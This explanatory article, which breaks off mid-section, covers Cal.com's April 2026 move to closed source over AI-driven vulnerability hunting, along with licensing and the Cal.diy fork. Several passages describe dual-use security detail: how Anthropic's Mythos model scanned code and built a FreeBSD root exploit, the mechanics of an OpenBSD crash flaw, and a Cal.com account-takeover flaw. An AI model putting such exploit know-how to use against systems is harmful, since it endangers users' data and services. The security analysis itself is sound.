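# Cal.com's move to closed source over AI vulnerability hunting (April 2026)

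## What Cal.com is and what it announced in April 2026

Cal.com is an American company that runs an online scheduling service of the same name. On April 14, 2026, it announced that it would stop publishing the service's source code, which had been public for five years. Its co-founder and chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, gave security as the reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (2026), writing that AI tools could now systematically scan public code for weaknesses and that staying open would put customer data at growing risk. A reduced version of the program stayed public under the new name Cal.diy.

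### The service and the data it holds

People use Cal.com to let others book time with them. A user connects a Google or Outlook calendar, sets their available hours and gets a personal link. Anyone with the link can pick a free slot, and both parties receive a calendar invitation. Larger customers use it to divide incoming bookings among a team, or build the booking engine into their own websites without showing the Cal.com name.

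The company therefore holds data on its customers and also on their guests, who may never have heard of it. Milos Puac's *Changelog* for the release that announced the closed-source move to users shows some of the information the system handles. That month's fixes included changes to text-message reminders, the notes guests type into a booking, a setting that should have hidden an organiser's email address, and payment processing. The system also records who is meeting whom and when, which can itself be sensitive. Sacra's *Cal.com*, a profile by a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, names an ADHD coaching service and a women's health provider among the businesses that schedule patients this way.

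### From Calendso to Cal.com

Peer Richelsen, the other founder, ran a hiring marketplace called Lean Hire and wanted scheduling software that he could adapt and build into it. Calendly, the market leader, was too restrictive for this, and he found no open source equivalent. He put up a page for one called Calendso, but dropped the idea when On Deck, which runs a fellowship for founders, bought Lean Hire in January 2021. Pumfleet, who had joined the waiting list, offered to take on the project. In an interview with Sarah Wright (2021), *How this open-source Calendly alternative rocketed to Product of the Day*, he recalled that work on a basic prototype continued for about three more weeks before its release on Product Hunt, a site where makers present new products. Calendso became the site's product of the month for April 2021.

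Calendso became Cal.com in September 2021, when it released version 1.0. The company's blog dates Richelsen's announcement, *Calendso rebrands to Cal.com and launches v.1.0* (2022), to September 2022, but that date is wrong, because he wrote in it that five months had passed since the Product Hunt launch and called the release a milestone of 2021.

A similar slip appears in the 2026 coverage. ZDNET's reporter, whose article Slashdot excerpted in *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*, wrote that the founders started the company in 2022 and quoted an early essay by Pumfleet beside that date. In the essay, *Open source*, Pumfleet looks back on events of 2021, so it probably does date from 2022, but the company is older. VentureBeat put the founding in June 2021, while Richelsen could not remember whether he and Pumfleet had incorporated before or after the April launch. Either way the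 year is 2021, and "five years" of open source is a fair count from the launch to the announcement.

The company earned its money from a hosted version of the program, which at first cost $12 per user per month and had a free plan from September 2021. Richelsen described its other income in Ben Rometsch's *Interview with Peer Richelsen* (2023), evidently recorded well before publication, when the company was less than a year old. The company took a commission of 0.5% plus ten cents on payments made through bookings, and it sold large companies support and custom engineering in contracts that usually started at six figures. People could run the program on their own servers for free. In his essay, Pumfleet called this playing the long game, in the hope that wide free use would bring the product to the attention of companies able to sign large deals.

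Sacra estimates that Cal.com's annual recurring revenue reached $6.2 million at the end of 2025 and $10 million in July 2026, with about 60% of it from enterprise contracts and another quarter from businesses that embed the booking engine in their own products. Investors had put in $7.4 million in December 2021 and $25 million in April 2022, the second time at a valuation of $150 million. The company had around 44 employees.

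Cal.com was a large open source project. Its code was on GitHub, where most such projects keep their repositories (a repository stores a program's files and their history). GitHub users can star projects they like, and Cal.com had more than 47,000 stars and nearly 1,000 contributors by Sacra's count. OpenAlternative's *Cal.com* page showed about 50,000 stars in November 2026. Those stars now belong to Cal.diy, because the company renamed the old public repository instead of starting a new one. Cal.com also claimed to be the largest project built with Next.js, a widely used framework for making websites in JavaScript. ZDNET repeated the claim without saying how size was measured, so it is hard to check.

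Cal.com has many contributors, but Richelsen told Rometsch that the company's own team had written perhaps 90 to 95% of the code, though many of those engineers had started as outside contributors.

### What the licenses allowed

Open source software has a license that lets anyone read, change and redistribute its source code. The owner of closed source, or proprietary, software keeps the code private or withholds the right to reuse it. What programmers call "source-available" code falls between the two, because the owner publishes it for reading but not for free use. Cal.com had both open source and source-available code, and the difference matters for what it gave up in 2026.

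Calendso began under the MIT license, a short permissive text that allows almost any reuse, including in proprietary products. The company soon moved to the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). Older GNU licenses require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source, but this rule doesn't cover web services, because their users never receive a copy of the program. The AGPL also requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish that version's source. A rival could still improve Cal.com's code and sell a booking service built on it, but would have to share the improvements. Pumfleet's *Changing to AGPLv3 and introducing the Enterprise Edition* cites the concern that big technology companies had absorbed MIT-licensed projects before.

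The same post introduced a second license. Features for large organisations, such as logging in through an employer's own account system, went into a separate folder of the public repository under commercial terms. Boris Mann's note *Cal.com* quotes those terms, under which nobody could use that code in production without a paid subscription for the right number of users. This applied even to self-hosting, which means running the software on one's own server instead of using the company's service. This common business model, in which the basic product is open source and some paid features are under a commercial license, is called open core.

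Pumfleet described publishing the enterprise folder as "open-sourcing" it, but it was not open source by the usual definition because outsiders could read the code but not freely use it. He also argued for publishing the code, which had been closed until then, on the grounds that researchers could review it and so improve its security. That argument is in tension with the 2026 decision.

### Terms from security work

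A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow. A serious one in Cal.com's code for tracking who has logged in became public in January 2026. GCVE's *Cal.com has an Authentication Bypass via Unvalidated Email in Custom JWT Callback* (2026), an entry in a public database of such flaws, records that the program accepted an email address sent by the user without checking that it belonged to them. An attacker who supplied someone else's address could get full access to that person's account. Version 6.0.7 fixed the flaw, and the entry recorded no known attacks. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and here it would have been little more than a request containing the victim's address.

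Testers look for such flaws in two ways. In white-box testing, they have the source code and can follow what the program does with each input, while in black-box testing they have only the running system and must infer how it works from its responses. When code is public, anyone can do white-box testing on their own copy without sending requests to the company's servers. Closing the code prevents outsiders from doing this, at least for code the company writes afterwards.

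Under coordinated disclosure, a tester who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes it only after the maker has had time to fix it. This works for both open and closed source programs, but it depends on the maker being able to fix flaws at least as fast as others can rediscover them.

### From April 7 to April 17

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Anthropic first gave it only to selected organisations. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. A week later, Pumfleet cited the flaw as a bug in "the BSD kernel". It's FOSS corrected the imprecise description in *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* and added that OpenBSD had since received a patch.

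Cal.com's blog then published a guest post by Huzaifa Ahmad, founder of Hex Security, which runs automated penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). The post is undated on Cal.com's site, but the blog WhyOps dates it to April 13. In the post, *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, Ahmad reported about 2,000 vulnerabilities from 90 days of tests at 28 companies. Ahmad argued that access to source code speeds up the search for vulnerabilities, but did not tell companies to close their code. The post also warned that closed source does not make anyone safe by default.

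The company's own announcement followed on Tuesday, April 14. On Wednesday, April 15, Pumfleet wrote on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead", and most readers heard the news that day from ZDNET, Slashdot and others. Some accounts therefore date the decision to April 15, mistaking the day of the coverage for the day of the announcement. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* distinguishes the two posts. Sacra's profile gives April 2025, a year too early.

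By April 17 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had added the case to its database of AI incidents. The entry, *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026), classes it as a "hazard", meaning harm was plausible but had not occurred. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

There is little evidence that Mythos, which appeared on April 7, prompted Cal.com to close its source on April 14. Pumfleet did use the OpenBSD bug as an example, but he told ZDNET that Claude Opus, a model already on general sale, could find vulnerabilities in the code. ZDNET also wrote, in a summary that the link collection Ben's Bites carried as *Cal.com, which provides scheduling software, is moving its core open-source codebase*, that the move was about the risks from modern AI tools in general, not Mythos. Pumfleet had not tried Mythos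 on his own code either. He said he had no access to it during a conversation on stage in Vancouver, whose transcript apenwarr published in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026).

The engineering work also points to an earlier start. Before the announcement, Cal.com had rewritten authentication and data handling in the version it ran for customers, and had maintained both a public and a private repository. A team of this size is unlikely to have done all that in seven days. Mythos probably affected the company's explanation of the decision more than the decision itself.

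### What the company decided

Keith Williams, the head of engineering, described the change in *Moving to closed-source*. The main step was to move the production code, which runs the service customers use, from a public repository to a private one. The company also removed the commercial features from the code it left public and renamed the public repository Cal.diy.

Cal.com moved its production code from the AGPL to a proprietary license. The enterprise features, which had never been fully open source, went from "source-available" to "closed source", as Puac put it to customers. Cal.diy moved from the AGPL to the MIT license, which Calendso had originally used. Anyone may now build a closed product on Cal.diy, whereas the AGPL would have prevented this for a service offered to the public.

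Accounts and access did not change for users of the hosted service. Customers who self-host the enterprise edition were to be invited to the private repository, so some people outside the company can still read the production code. The rest of the public lost access, including independent researchers and anyone who wanted to inspect the code before trusting the service with a calendar.

Pumfleet presented the step as reversible. He wrote that, as the security landscape evolves, "we hope that one day we can return to open source," and he told ZDNET that the company would open its code again if the situation changed. He set no date for a review and did not say what change would be enough.

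## What stayed public as Cal.diy and what was removed

Cal.diy is the old public Cal.com repository without its commercial features. It kept its history, stars and open issues, but has a new name, license and maintainers.

### How the company separated the code

Cal.com was already building its commercial product in a private repository while the public one, calcom/cal.com, was still open. According to Williams, the engineers created a branch (a parallel line of development) in the private repository and kept it in sync with the public repository's main branch. They compared code against this branch to identify and remove the commercial features, and used it to confirm that the automated checks passed. They then renamed the public repository calcom/cal.diy.

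The renamed repository's history still contained the full program from before the split, as a commenter called miki123211 pointed out in petecooper's Hacker News thread *Cal.diy* (2026). That older code may or may not help someone attack the private product.

The company also had to rebuild years of automation for the private repository. Its engineers edited nearly every existing GitHub workflow (an automated job, such as one that tests each proposed change) because it referred to the old repository by name. Cal.diy has 53 workflows and the private repository has 62. The public tests that try the program against Google's and Stripe's systems stopped running at the handover because they need credentials, which Williams left the new maintainers to supply.

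While the company maintained both repositories, its engineers copied each security fix from the repository that received it first to the other. The fixes included updates to two outside components with critical flaws. Williams describes this practice only for the period before the handover, and the post contains no promise that later fixes to the private product will reach Cal.diy.

### What the company removed

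Williams lists twelve groups of features that are no longer in the public code.

| Removed | What it does |
|---|---|
| Organizations and teams | Puts several people under one account, with shared availability, team bookings and permissions |
| Routing forms | Ask visitors questions and send them to the right person or type of meeting |
| Workflows | Send reminders and follow-ups automatically (unrelated to GitHub's workflows) |
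| Instant booking | Lets a visitor ask for a meeting that starts at once |
| AI phone | Makes telephone calls through the company's Cal.ai product |
| Attributes and segments | Label team members and filter them by those labels |
| SAML and single sign-on | Let staff log in through their employer's account system |
| Insights | Provides analytics and reports |
| API v1 | The older interface through which other programs control Cal.com |
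| Booking audit | Logs what happened to each booking |
| Impersonation | Lets an administrator act as another user |
| Enterprise screens | Cover license setup, billing, compliance documents, AI translation and premium usernames |

Most of these features serve organizations more than individuals, but individuals may also have used API v1 to connect other software. That software will not work with Cal.diy until someone adapts it to API v2, which remains public except for its team and organization functions.

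Cal.diy also keeps the scheduling engine, booking pages and app store. In November 2026 the software directory OpenAlternative described the scheduling core as complete. Users can set up recurring bookings and events with several seats, take payments through Stripe or PayPal, and leave buffers between meetings. The program still connects to Google, Outlook and Apple calendars, to Zoom and other video services, and to customer databases such as Salesforce.

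A physiotherapy clinic with five practitioners, for example, might run the program on its own server. With the full version, it can offer patients a single booking page. Patients describe their complaint in a routing form, which matches them with a suitable practitioner, and a workflow texts them the day before their appointment. If a booking moves unexpectedly, the manager can check the audit log to find out why.

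With Cal.diy, each practitioner has a separate page and calendar. The clinic can put all five pages on its website, but patients must choose between them, and there is no shared page showing the first free slot across the team. The clinic could send reminders by connecting Cal.diy to an automation tool such as Zapier or n8n, but somebody would have to set up and maintain the connection, and patients' details would pass through one more system.

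A clinic with a contract for the self-hosted enterprise edition avoids these losses, because Cal.com gives such customers access to the private repository. Williams wrote that all free features remain in Cal.diy, but theturtletalks, a self-hoster in the Hacker News thread, said their existing copy had team features, though "a bit hacky" ones, that Cal.diy would lack. The license may already have reserved those features for paying customers, since the old repository mixed free and commercial code.

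### From the AGPL to the MIT license

Under the AGPL, a competitor that sold a service built on a modified version of Cal.com's code had to share its changes. Cal.com also sold licenses that removed this requirement. In the old README, the introductory file on a repository's front page, the company told readers to keep their source public or "acquire a commercial license". An old copy of the repository, *Cal.com (formerly Calendso)*, still displayed those terms in August 2026.

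The MIT license requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and license text in copies. A competitor can now take Cal.diy, write its own team scheduling and reminders, and sell the result as a closed hosted service without paying Cal.com or sharing any code. It is still not allowed to take the old enterprise features from the repository's history, because Cal.com published those under commercial terms.

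Cal.com probably loses little money from the change. Enterprise contracts bring in most of its revenue, and it withheld the features those customers pay for. The MIT license also lets Cal.com copy volunteers' improvements to Cal.diy into its private product, provided it preserves the license notice. Under the AGPL, it would have needed each volunteer's separate permission to do this without publishing the product's source.

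Cal.com could change the license because it had contributor license agreements. Outside contributors normally hold the copyright in what they write, and these agreements either transfer the copyright to the company or let it release the code on other terms. Cal.com cited them in its *Cal.com Longevity Guarantee*, which promised that if it ever stopped supporting its repositories, ownership would pass to the top four contributors. The agreements would then provide the basis for relicensing both the AGPL code and the enterprise code.

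In the same guarantee, the company called its core repository "a public good". The promise applied only if the company ended its support, so continuing development in private did not obviously trigger it.

On Hacker News, nextaccountic recommended the AGPL as a safeguard against a change like this, arguing that a company cannot close AGPL code, especially once it has accepted outside contributions. But Cal.com did close such code, which is possible when contributors have signed an agreement giving the company control over the license. Another commenter, j1elo, advised projects to accept many contributions without such an agreement, since the company would then need each contributor's consent to close the code. Either way, anyone who already has the older AGPL code may keep using it under that license.

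### Who maintains Cal.diy and whom it is for

Former Cal.com interns maintain Cal.diy. According to Williams, they built features, reviewed code and debugged production problems during their internships, so they know the program well. Williams does not say how many there are or whether the company pays them. The repository is still in Cal.com's GitHub account, but the company's own engineers work on the commercial product.

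The Cal.diy README opens with a warning that the program is "strictly recommended for personal, non-production use" and that people use it at their own risk. It directs anyone with commercial needs to Cal.com. But Williams wrote that preparing the handover had meant "treating the public repo as a production codebase, not an afterthought".

The two statements are compatible, because Williams was describing the care the engineers took before the handover and the warning applies to use afterwards. But the change was abrupt for businesses that host the program themselves. FlamingMoe, another Hacker News commenter, quoted an earlier Cal.com blog post that recommended self-hosting to companies with sensitive information. Further down, the README still has instructions for a production environment.

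In the thread, raphaelcosta quoted a blunter email in which Cal.com asked a customer not to use Cal.diy because it was "not intended for enterprise use". The company also said it would stop providing public Docker images, which are ready-made packages for installing a program on a server, so the customer's team would have to build its own. At the end of May, the README still linked to an image for Cal.diy.

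Commenters disagreed about the warning's purpose. Ethee took it as protection against legal liability. Reubend replied that the license already disclaims liability, and suspected that Cal.com was preparing users for slower security fixes. The evidence since April is patchy, but it gives some support to Reubend's reading.

### Activity since the split

Cal.diy has become more popular since the split. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open source projects, counted 41,161 stars on April 15, and OpenAlternative counted 50,443 on November 28. But growth has slowed. In late May, SourcePulse's *cal.diy by calcom* showed 2,583 new stars in 30 days, compared with 927 in the 30 days to November 28.

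The development record is more useful than the star count, because stars measure attention and take one click to give. SourcePulse also counted 212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and 61 issues (bug reports and requests) in the same 30 days, so plenty of people were still offering help. The maintainers accepted changes less steadily. The latest commit, or saved change, was about a week old in late May and 15 days old on November 28. The repository had averaged almost nine commits a day over a little more than five years, reaching 16,437 by the end of May. The maintainers also inherited a backlog, with 1,423 issues open on April 15.

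Cal.diy had not published a numbered release by late November. The latest version was still 6.2.0, which *github calcom/cal.com v6.2.0* dates to about March 2, six weeks before the split. The company had previously released 31 versions in the 6.0 and 6.1 series, and its April changelog for customers covered version 6.4.

Version 6.2.0 is also not strictly Cal.diy. Its release notes include a fix to the page for team members, a feature the company later removed. Anyone who wants the reduced MIT edition has to take the current code from the main branch, which has no release number to show which fixes it contains.

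### Published vulnerabilities

Since the split, at least eight entries naming Cal.diy have appeared in the CVE catalogue, the international register of known vulnerabilities. That total makes Cal.diy's record look worse than it is, because Cal.com had fixed two of the flaws long before their entries were published in July 2026 under the repository's new name. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71389* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers a flaw inherited from the Next.js framework that let outsiders run their own code on the server. It has the highest possible severity score, 10, but version 5.9.9 fixed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-58355* (2026) covers cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a victim's browser. Version 4.7.16 fixed that flaw.

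Three more entries date from May and mention no version newer than 4.9.4. All three include the statement that the vendor "did not respond in any way" to an early message. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9303* (2026) covers cross-site request forgery, which makes a user's browser send requests the user did not intend. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9304* (2026) covers a related flaw that makes the server send requests for an attacker. INCIBE lists both as low severity.

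The third, of medium severity, could expose personal information from bookings. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-9349* (2026), an exploit was already public when the entry appeared on May 24. VulDB's *Submit #812177* (2026) shows that a user reported the flaw to VulDB, a vulnerability database, on April 24, ten days after Cal.com's announcement, and that VulDB accepted the report 29 days later.

The missing reply is only weak evidence of neglect. None of the entries identifies who contacted the vendor or through which channel. A maintainer could also easily have dismissed the submission, because its account of the impact ends in strings of nearly meaningless adverbs that resemble unedited machine-written text. It is also unclear whether the current code has the flaw, since the entry lists only versions 4.9.0 to 4.9.4. A forecast attached to GCVE's entry in September put the chance of exploitation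 at about 0.4%.

The remaining three entries are more important because they concern version 6.2.0 or the main branch. OSV's *CVE-2026-63768* (2026), published on July 20, describes an open redirect, which lets an attacker use a link to a trusted Cal.diy site to send visitors to a fraudulent page. In this case somebody did propose a fix, probably very soon after the flaw's public report. OSV, a database of flaws in open source software, links to report 29679 and proposed fix 29681, and GitHub numbers reports and proposals in one sequence. The entry does not state whether the maintainers accepted the fix, but no numbered release had included it by late November.

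A more serious flaw became public on August 12. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57858* (2026) rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Someone with an account on a Cal.diy server could plant code that runs in the browser of everyone who visits a public booking page. That code could take over visitors' sessions and spread to other pages. The flaw affects every version from 2.1.1 to 6.2.0, so it was in public code for years. As of mid-August, OSV's *CVE-2026-57858* (2026) did not link to a fix.

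The risk depends on who has accounts. Only the owner could plant the code on a single-user server, which the README recommends. But if a clinic's five practitioners share a server, one stolen password could put every patient who books at risk.

Self-hosters who rely on automatic scanners may miss both the redirect and scripting flaws. OSV's descriptions include version 6.2.0 among the affected versions, but its lists of affected versions stop at 6.1.16, and its machine-readable data mark 6.2.0 as the fixed version. A scanner that uses those data could wrongly report 6.2.0, the latest release, as safe.

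*CVE-2024-58354 Detail*, an entry in the United States government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in the public repository's automation. The flaw could let an outsider change or delete code in the repository, and so potentially tamper with what self-hosters download. The entry appeared on July 23, 2026, with the note that "no patched version is available". The 2024 in its number suggests that the flaw is older than the split.

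These entries can't be used to measure reliably how fast the maintainers fix flaws, because none gives both the date a flaw was reported to them and the date a fix was accepted. The clearest change is in how fixes reach users. When the login flaw became public in January, self-hosters could install version 6.0.7. Since the split, they have had to follow the main branch or wait for a release.

### Forks and replacements

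By early December 2026, no independent continuation of Cal.com that restores the removed features had gained a visible following. Ecosyste.ms counted 12,609 forks in April, but a GitHub fork is any personal copy of a repository, and contributors routinely make one to propose a change.

In the Hacker News thread, miki123211 had expected a community fork like Valkey or OpenTofu, which began after the owners of the database Redis and the infrastructure tool Terraform adopted more restrictive licenses. The commenter concluded that few people could have been using Cal.com's open source version.

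The state of the old code is another possible explanation. Is it really FOSS?, a site that examines projects' claims to be free software, found that Cal.com's AGPL code appeared to rely on the commercial code and did not work as provided without it. Anyone who forked the program from before the split would have to replace the commercial parts or get a commercial license. Cal.diy is a cleaner starting point because Cal.com has already separated the open code from the commercial code. The fork's developers would still have to write team scheduling, routing forms and reminders from scratch.

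In the thread, \_ache\_ recommended calrs, a new AGPL-licensed scheduler, as an alternative. Other commenters said people at the software company Vates had written it largely with AI. Another commenter, conradev, was tempted to add the paid features to Cal.diy and estimated that the AI usage would cost less than a $630 domain name for the finished product, but nobody in the thread reported having done it.

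## Cal.com's case for closing its code

Cal.com's founders argued that a shortage of skilled attackers had protected their public code, and that AI was ending the shortage. Pumfleet made this case in the April 14 announcement, on LinkedIn, in an interview with ZDNET and in two appearances at the Web Summit conference in Vancouver in May. He did not set out the whole argument in any one of them, and readers who defended the company supplied one important step.

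### Cheap searches for flaws

Pumfleet wrote that breaking into an application used to take a highly skilled hacker with years of experience and plenty of time. Even skilled people lacked the patience to find everything, so a serious flaw could sit unnoticed in public code for years. Defenders were limited by the same shortage of attention. Richelsen said in remarks that Slashdot excerpted that open source security "always relied on people to find and fix any problems".

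An AI tool can instead go through an entire codebase file by file. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Mythos. The company put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To divide up the work, it first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that handles logins might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then took different files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, guessed at a possible flaw and ran the program to test it. A final copy checked the reports and filtered out the trivial ones.

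A thousand of these runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or a few hundred dollars per finding. Pumfleet went further and called AI scanning and exploitation "near zero-cost", according to the security company Strix in *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026). Strix also quotes Cal.com's argument that "transparency becomes exposure", and the forum software company Discourse (2026) responded to the same two ideas. Neither phrase is in the announcement, and both probably come from Pumfleet's LinkedIn post declaring open source dead.

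"Near zero" is an exaggeration for a search as thorough as Anthropic's. But OpenBSD's developers have spent decades looking for flaws in their code, and Cal.com's scheduling program is probably a much easier target.

Pumfleet also told ZDNET that "100x more hackers" were now studying the blueprint to the vault. He gave no basis for the number, which is best read as a figure of speech. There is better evidence that attackers need less skill than before. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos overnight to find a way to run their own code on another machine, and had a complete exploit by morning.

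Criminals could not use Mythos in April, so Pumfleet's case rested on models already on sale, such as Claude Opus. Anthropic's tests only partly support his case. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits without help. It turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

This gap matters less for Cal.com than for a browser. A Firefox exploit has to get past several layers of protection, but exploiting the Cal.com login flaw that became public in January took only a simple request. Someone who can find a flaw like that can usually exploit it too.

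Cal.com's founders expect attackers to look first at open source software. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, also predicts that it will be the most heavily targeted, because vulnerabilities are easier to find in source code.

### Why one missed flaw is enough

AI makes it easier for defenders to search for flaws too, so it does not by itself favor attackers. Cal.com's argument also depends on the premise that an attacker has to find only one usable flaw, while the company has to fix them all. The founders' main statements don't spell this out, but a Slashdot commenter wrote that hackers need just one vulnerability that the software maker's own scanners missed.

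Junta added in the thread that AI's mistakes usually harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose tool gets something wrong usually loses only a little time, but a company that accepts a faulty automatic fix may open a new hole or lose customers' data. DarkOx pointed out that each new model can reveal flaws earlier ones missed, so defenders have to search the code again every time one comes out, and finish before an attacker does.

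This is a lot of security work for a company of about 44 people. "We want to be a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company," Pumfleet told ZDNET.

The founders also stressed what a successful attacker would get. Cal.com's hosted service keeps many customers' bookings in one system, so a single flaw can expose all of them. An attacker who takes over an account may also get the access tokens for connected services, such as the owner's Google or Outlook calendar. Pumfleet said the company would not risk this data "for our love of open source".

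Cal.com concluded that it should take away attackers' easiest route, which was access to the source code. Without it, an attacker has to probe the running service, where the company has a chance to notice and block the requests.

In its announcement, Cal.com called closing its code an imperfect solution. At a Web Summit press conference, according to a transcript published by apenwarr, Pumfleet described it as one available way to reduce the risk. He justified the move with Hex Security's estimate that open source applications are five to ten times easier to hack.

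### Scanners that disagree

Many critics replied that Cal.com should run the AI scanners itself and fix whatever they find. In a part of his case that received much less attention, Pumfleet said at the press conference that the company did run them. It had six scanning its code in parallel, and "they all find different things".

He blamed the inconsistency of current AI. In an onstage conversation with Avery Pennarun, he said that Claude and a GPT model will give different reviews of the same proposed change. The company therefore had no "single source of truth" about whether its application was secure. It could fix everything the six scanners reported and still not know how much was left.

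The overlap between two scanners' findings gives some indication of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose each scanner finds 30 real flaws, and 27 are on both lists. The second scanner has caught nine-tenths of what the first one found, so it probably catches about nine-tenths of all the flaws. That puts the total at around 33, and the two lists already cover nearly all of them.

If only three flaws are on both lists, the second scanner has found a tenth of what the first one found. The same reasoning gives a total of about 300 flaws, of which the two scanners together have found 57. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

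Pumfleet's remark suggests that Cal.com is closer to the second case, which would be a good reason to worry. But he gave no figures, and the estimate works only if the reported flaws are real. Two scanners are unlikely to report the same false alarm, so many false alarms would also make their lists very different. If six scanners "all find different things", hundreds of flaws may remain, or the scanners may be unreliable.

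Real flaws are hard to tell from false ones in this kind of software. Carlini and colleagues could check for errors in how a program uses memory with a standard tool that confirms them almost perfectly. They had no equivalent for logic flaws, where the program runs normally but allows something it should forbid. The serious flaws that became public in January were logic flaws.

Cal.com did not think scanning was enough because scanners disagreed with each other, but they can disagree about private code as well. Closing the repository only reduced the number of people who could run a seventh scanner on new code and find something the first six had missed. It did not help the company learn how many flaws remained.

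### What researchers had found in Cal.com

The January login flaw gave the founders reason to take the danger seriously. OSV's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and traces it back to version 3.1.6, so it had survived many releases in public code. HEAL Security, a security news site, reports that two-factor authentication did not stop the attack and that Cal.com patched its hosted service immediately. It credits the discovery to a researcher called jaydns, who reported the flaw through Veri-Labs.

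That flaw became public on January 13. On January 29, *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings* (Underhill, 2026) reported a different set of flaws that researchers at Gecko Security had found in the hosted service. The worst also let an attacker take over any account, through the signup page for people invited to join an organization.

The attacker first created an invitation link for their own organization, then used it to sign up with the victim's email address and a new password. Cal.com should have rejected the signup because the address already had an account. But if the victim was a member of an organization, the first check could miss the account, and the next check searched for existing users only within the attacker's organization. When neither check found the account, Cal.com replaced the victim's password with the new one and moved the account into the attacker's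 organization, without warning the victim.

Gecko also found that some of the internal addresses the program uses to fetch bookings did not check who was making the request. Any logged-in user could read or delete any booking on the platform. The exposed data included attendees' names, email addresses and meeting history. Cal.com fixed the flaws, and Underhill advised users to run version 6.0.8 or later. Gecko had shown that the attacks worked, but there was no public evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

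Gecko probably worked from the source code, though Underhill does not say whether it did. Underhill explains which users the faulty check searched for and which database operation then overwrote the password. Someone testing only from outside could have seen that the takeover worked, but would have had to guess those details. Underhill also presents the research as an example of what AI-assisted analysis can do with flaws that involve several steps.

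If so, the Gecko case is the best direct evidence for the founders' argument. Outsiders with AI tools found a way into every account, most likely by reading the public code. The case doesn't show that criminals were doing the same, and the researchers who found the flaws had no wish to use them.

The third set of reports came just before the announcement. Strix, whose AI agents search software for vulnerabilities, wrote on April 15 that it had been privately reporting flaws to Cal.com "over the last few weeks". It praised the engineers' response but withheld details because some of the flaws were still unpatched. Cal.com therefore knew its product had unpatched flaws on the day it announced the change, and had reason to think that anyone with similar tools could find them.

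Strix does not say how many flaws it reported, how serious they were or whether its agents had read the source code. Its agents can also test a running service without the code, so these reports are weak evidence that publishing the code was the problem. Strix sells this kind of testing too, so it has an interest in showing that it works.

The announcement names neither Gecko nor Strix, though both fit Pumfleet's description of a "wave of AI security startups". The January findings are more likely to have influenced the decision, because the engineers were probably already preparing the private repository when Strix was sending its reports.

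### The 27-year-old flaw

The announcement gave the 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel" as its example of what AI could do. Pumfleet added that AI had "generated working exploits in a matter of hours". He appears to have combined two findings from Anthropic's report, one about OpenBSD and one about FreeBSD, a separate system also descended from BSD.

The OpenBSD flaw was in the code that keeps track of data sent over a network. When some data goes missing, the receiving computer reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch made sense, but not the start.

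An attacker could report a start about two billion positions away from any real one. OpenBSD's arithmetic failed on a number that far off, so it treated the position as both before a gap and after all the data received so far. It then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. An attacker could do this repeatedly to keep a machine out of service, but Carlini and colleagues describe no way to use the flaw to steal data or take control.

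The exploit that took several hours was for a 17-year-old flaw in the part of FreeBSD that shares files over a network. FreeBSD copied up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with room for 96, and the rest overwrote the memory next to it. With no human help after the first request, Mythos found the flaw and worked out how to use the overflow to add an attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in as administrator. The instructions for this were too long for one message, so Mythos split them across six. The exploit let anyone on the internet take full control of a vulnerable server.

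In Pumfleet's example, the age and the reputation for security come from OpenBSD, but the alarming exploit comes from FreeBSD. Anthropic's procedure called for a working demonstration of each flaw, so Mythos presumably produced something that crashed OpenBSD too. But a reader of the announcement would think AI had broken into one of the most secure systems in the world, and the report doesn't describe a break-in to OpenBSD. In Vancouver a month later, Pumfleet named FreeBSD and Firefox instead.

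Correcting the mistake barely weakens his argument, because the FreeBSD exploit is the more serious of the two. It also somewhat supports his claim about older models, because Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent security company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, although people had to guide it.

The larger problem is that neither flaw is much like those in Cal.com. Both are memory errors in C code, a kind rarely found in JavaScript web applications. Anthropic's report also describes flaws that would have suited Pumfleet's argument better. Mythos found many logic flaws in web applications, including some that let people log in without a password and others that let outsiders make themselves administrators. Anthropic gave no details because none of the flaws it had reported were fixed yet, but they sound very similar to what jaydns and Gecko had found in Cal.com.

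### A model that Cal.com could not use

The BSD example came from Mythos, but Cal.com was reacting to AI tools in general. "We saw this coming anyway," Pumfleet told ZDNET's Vaughan-Nichols, according to the news site Claw Times.

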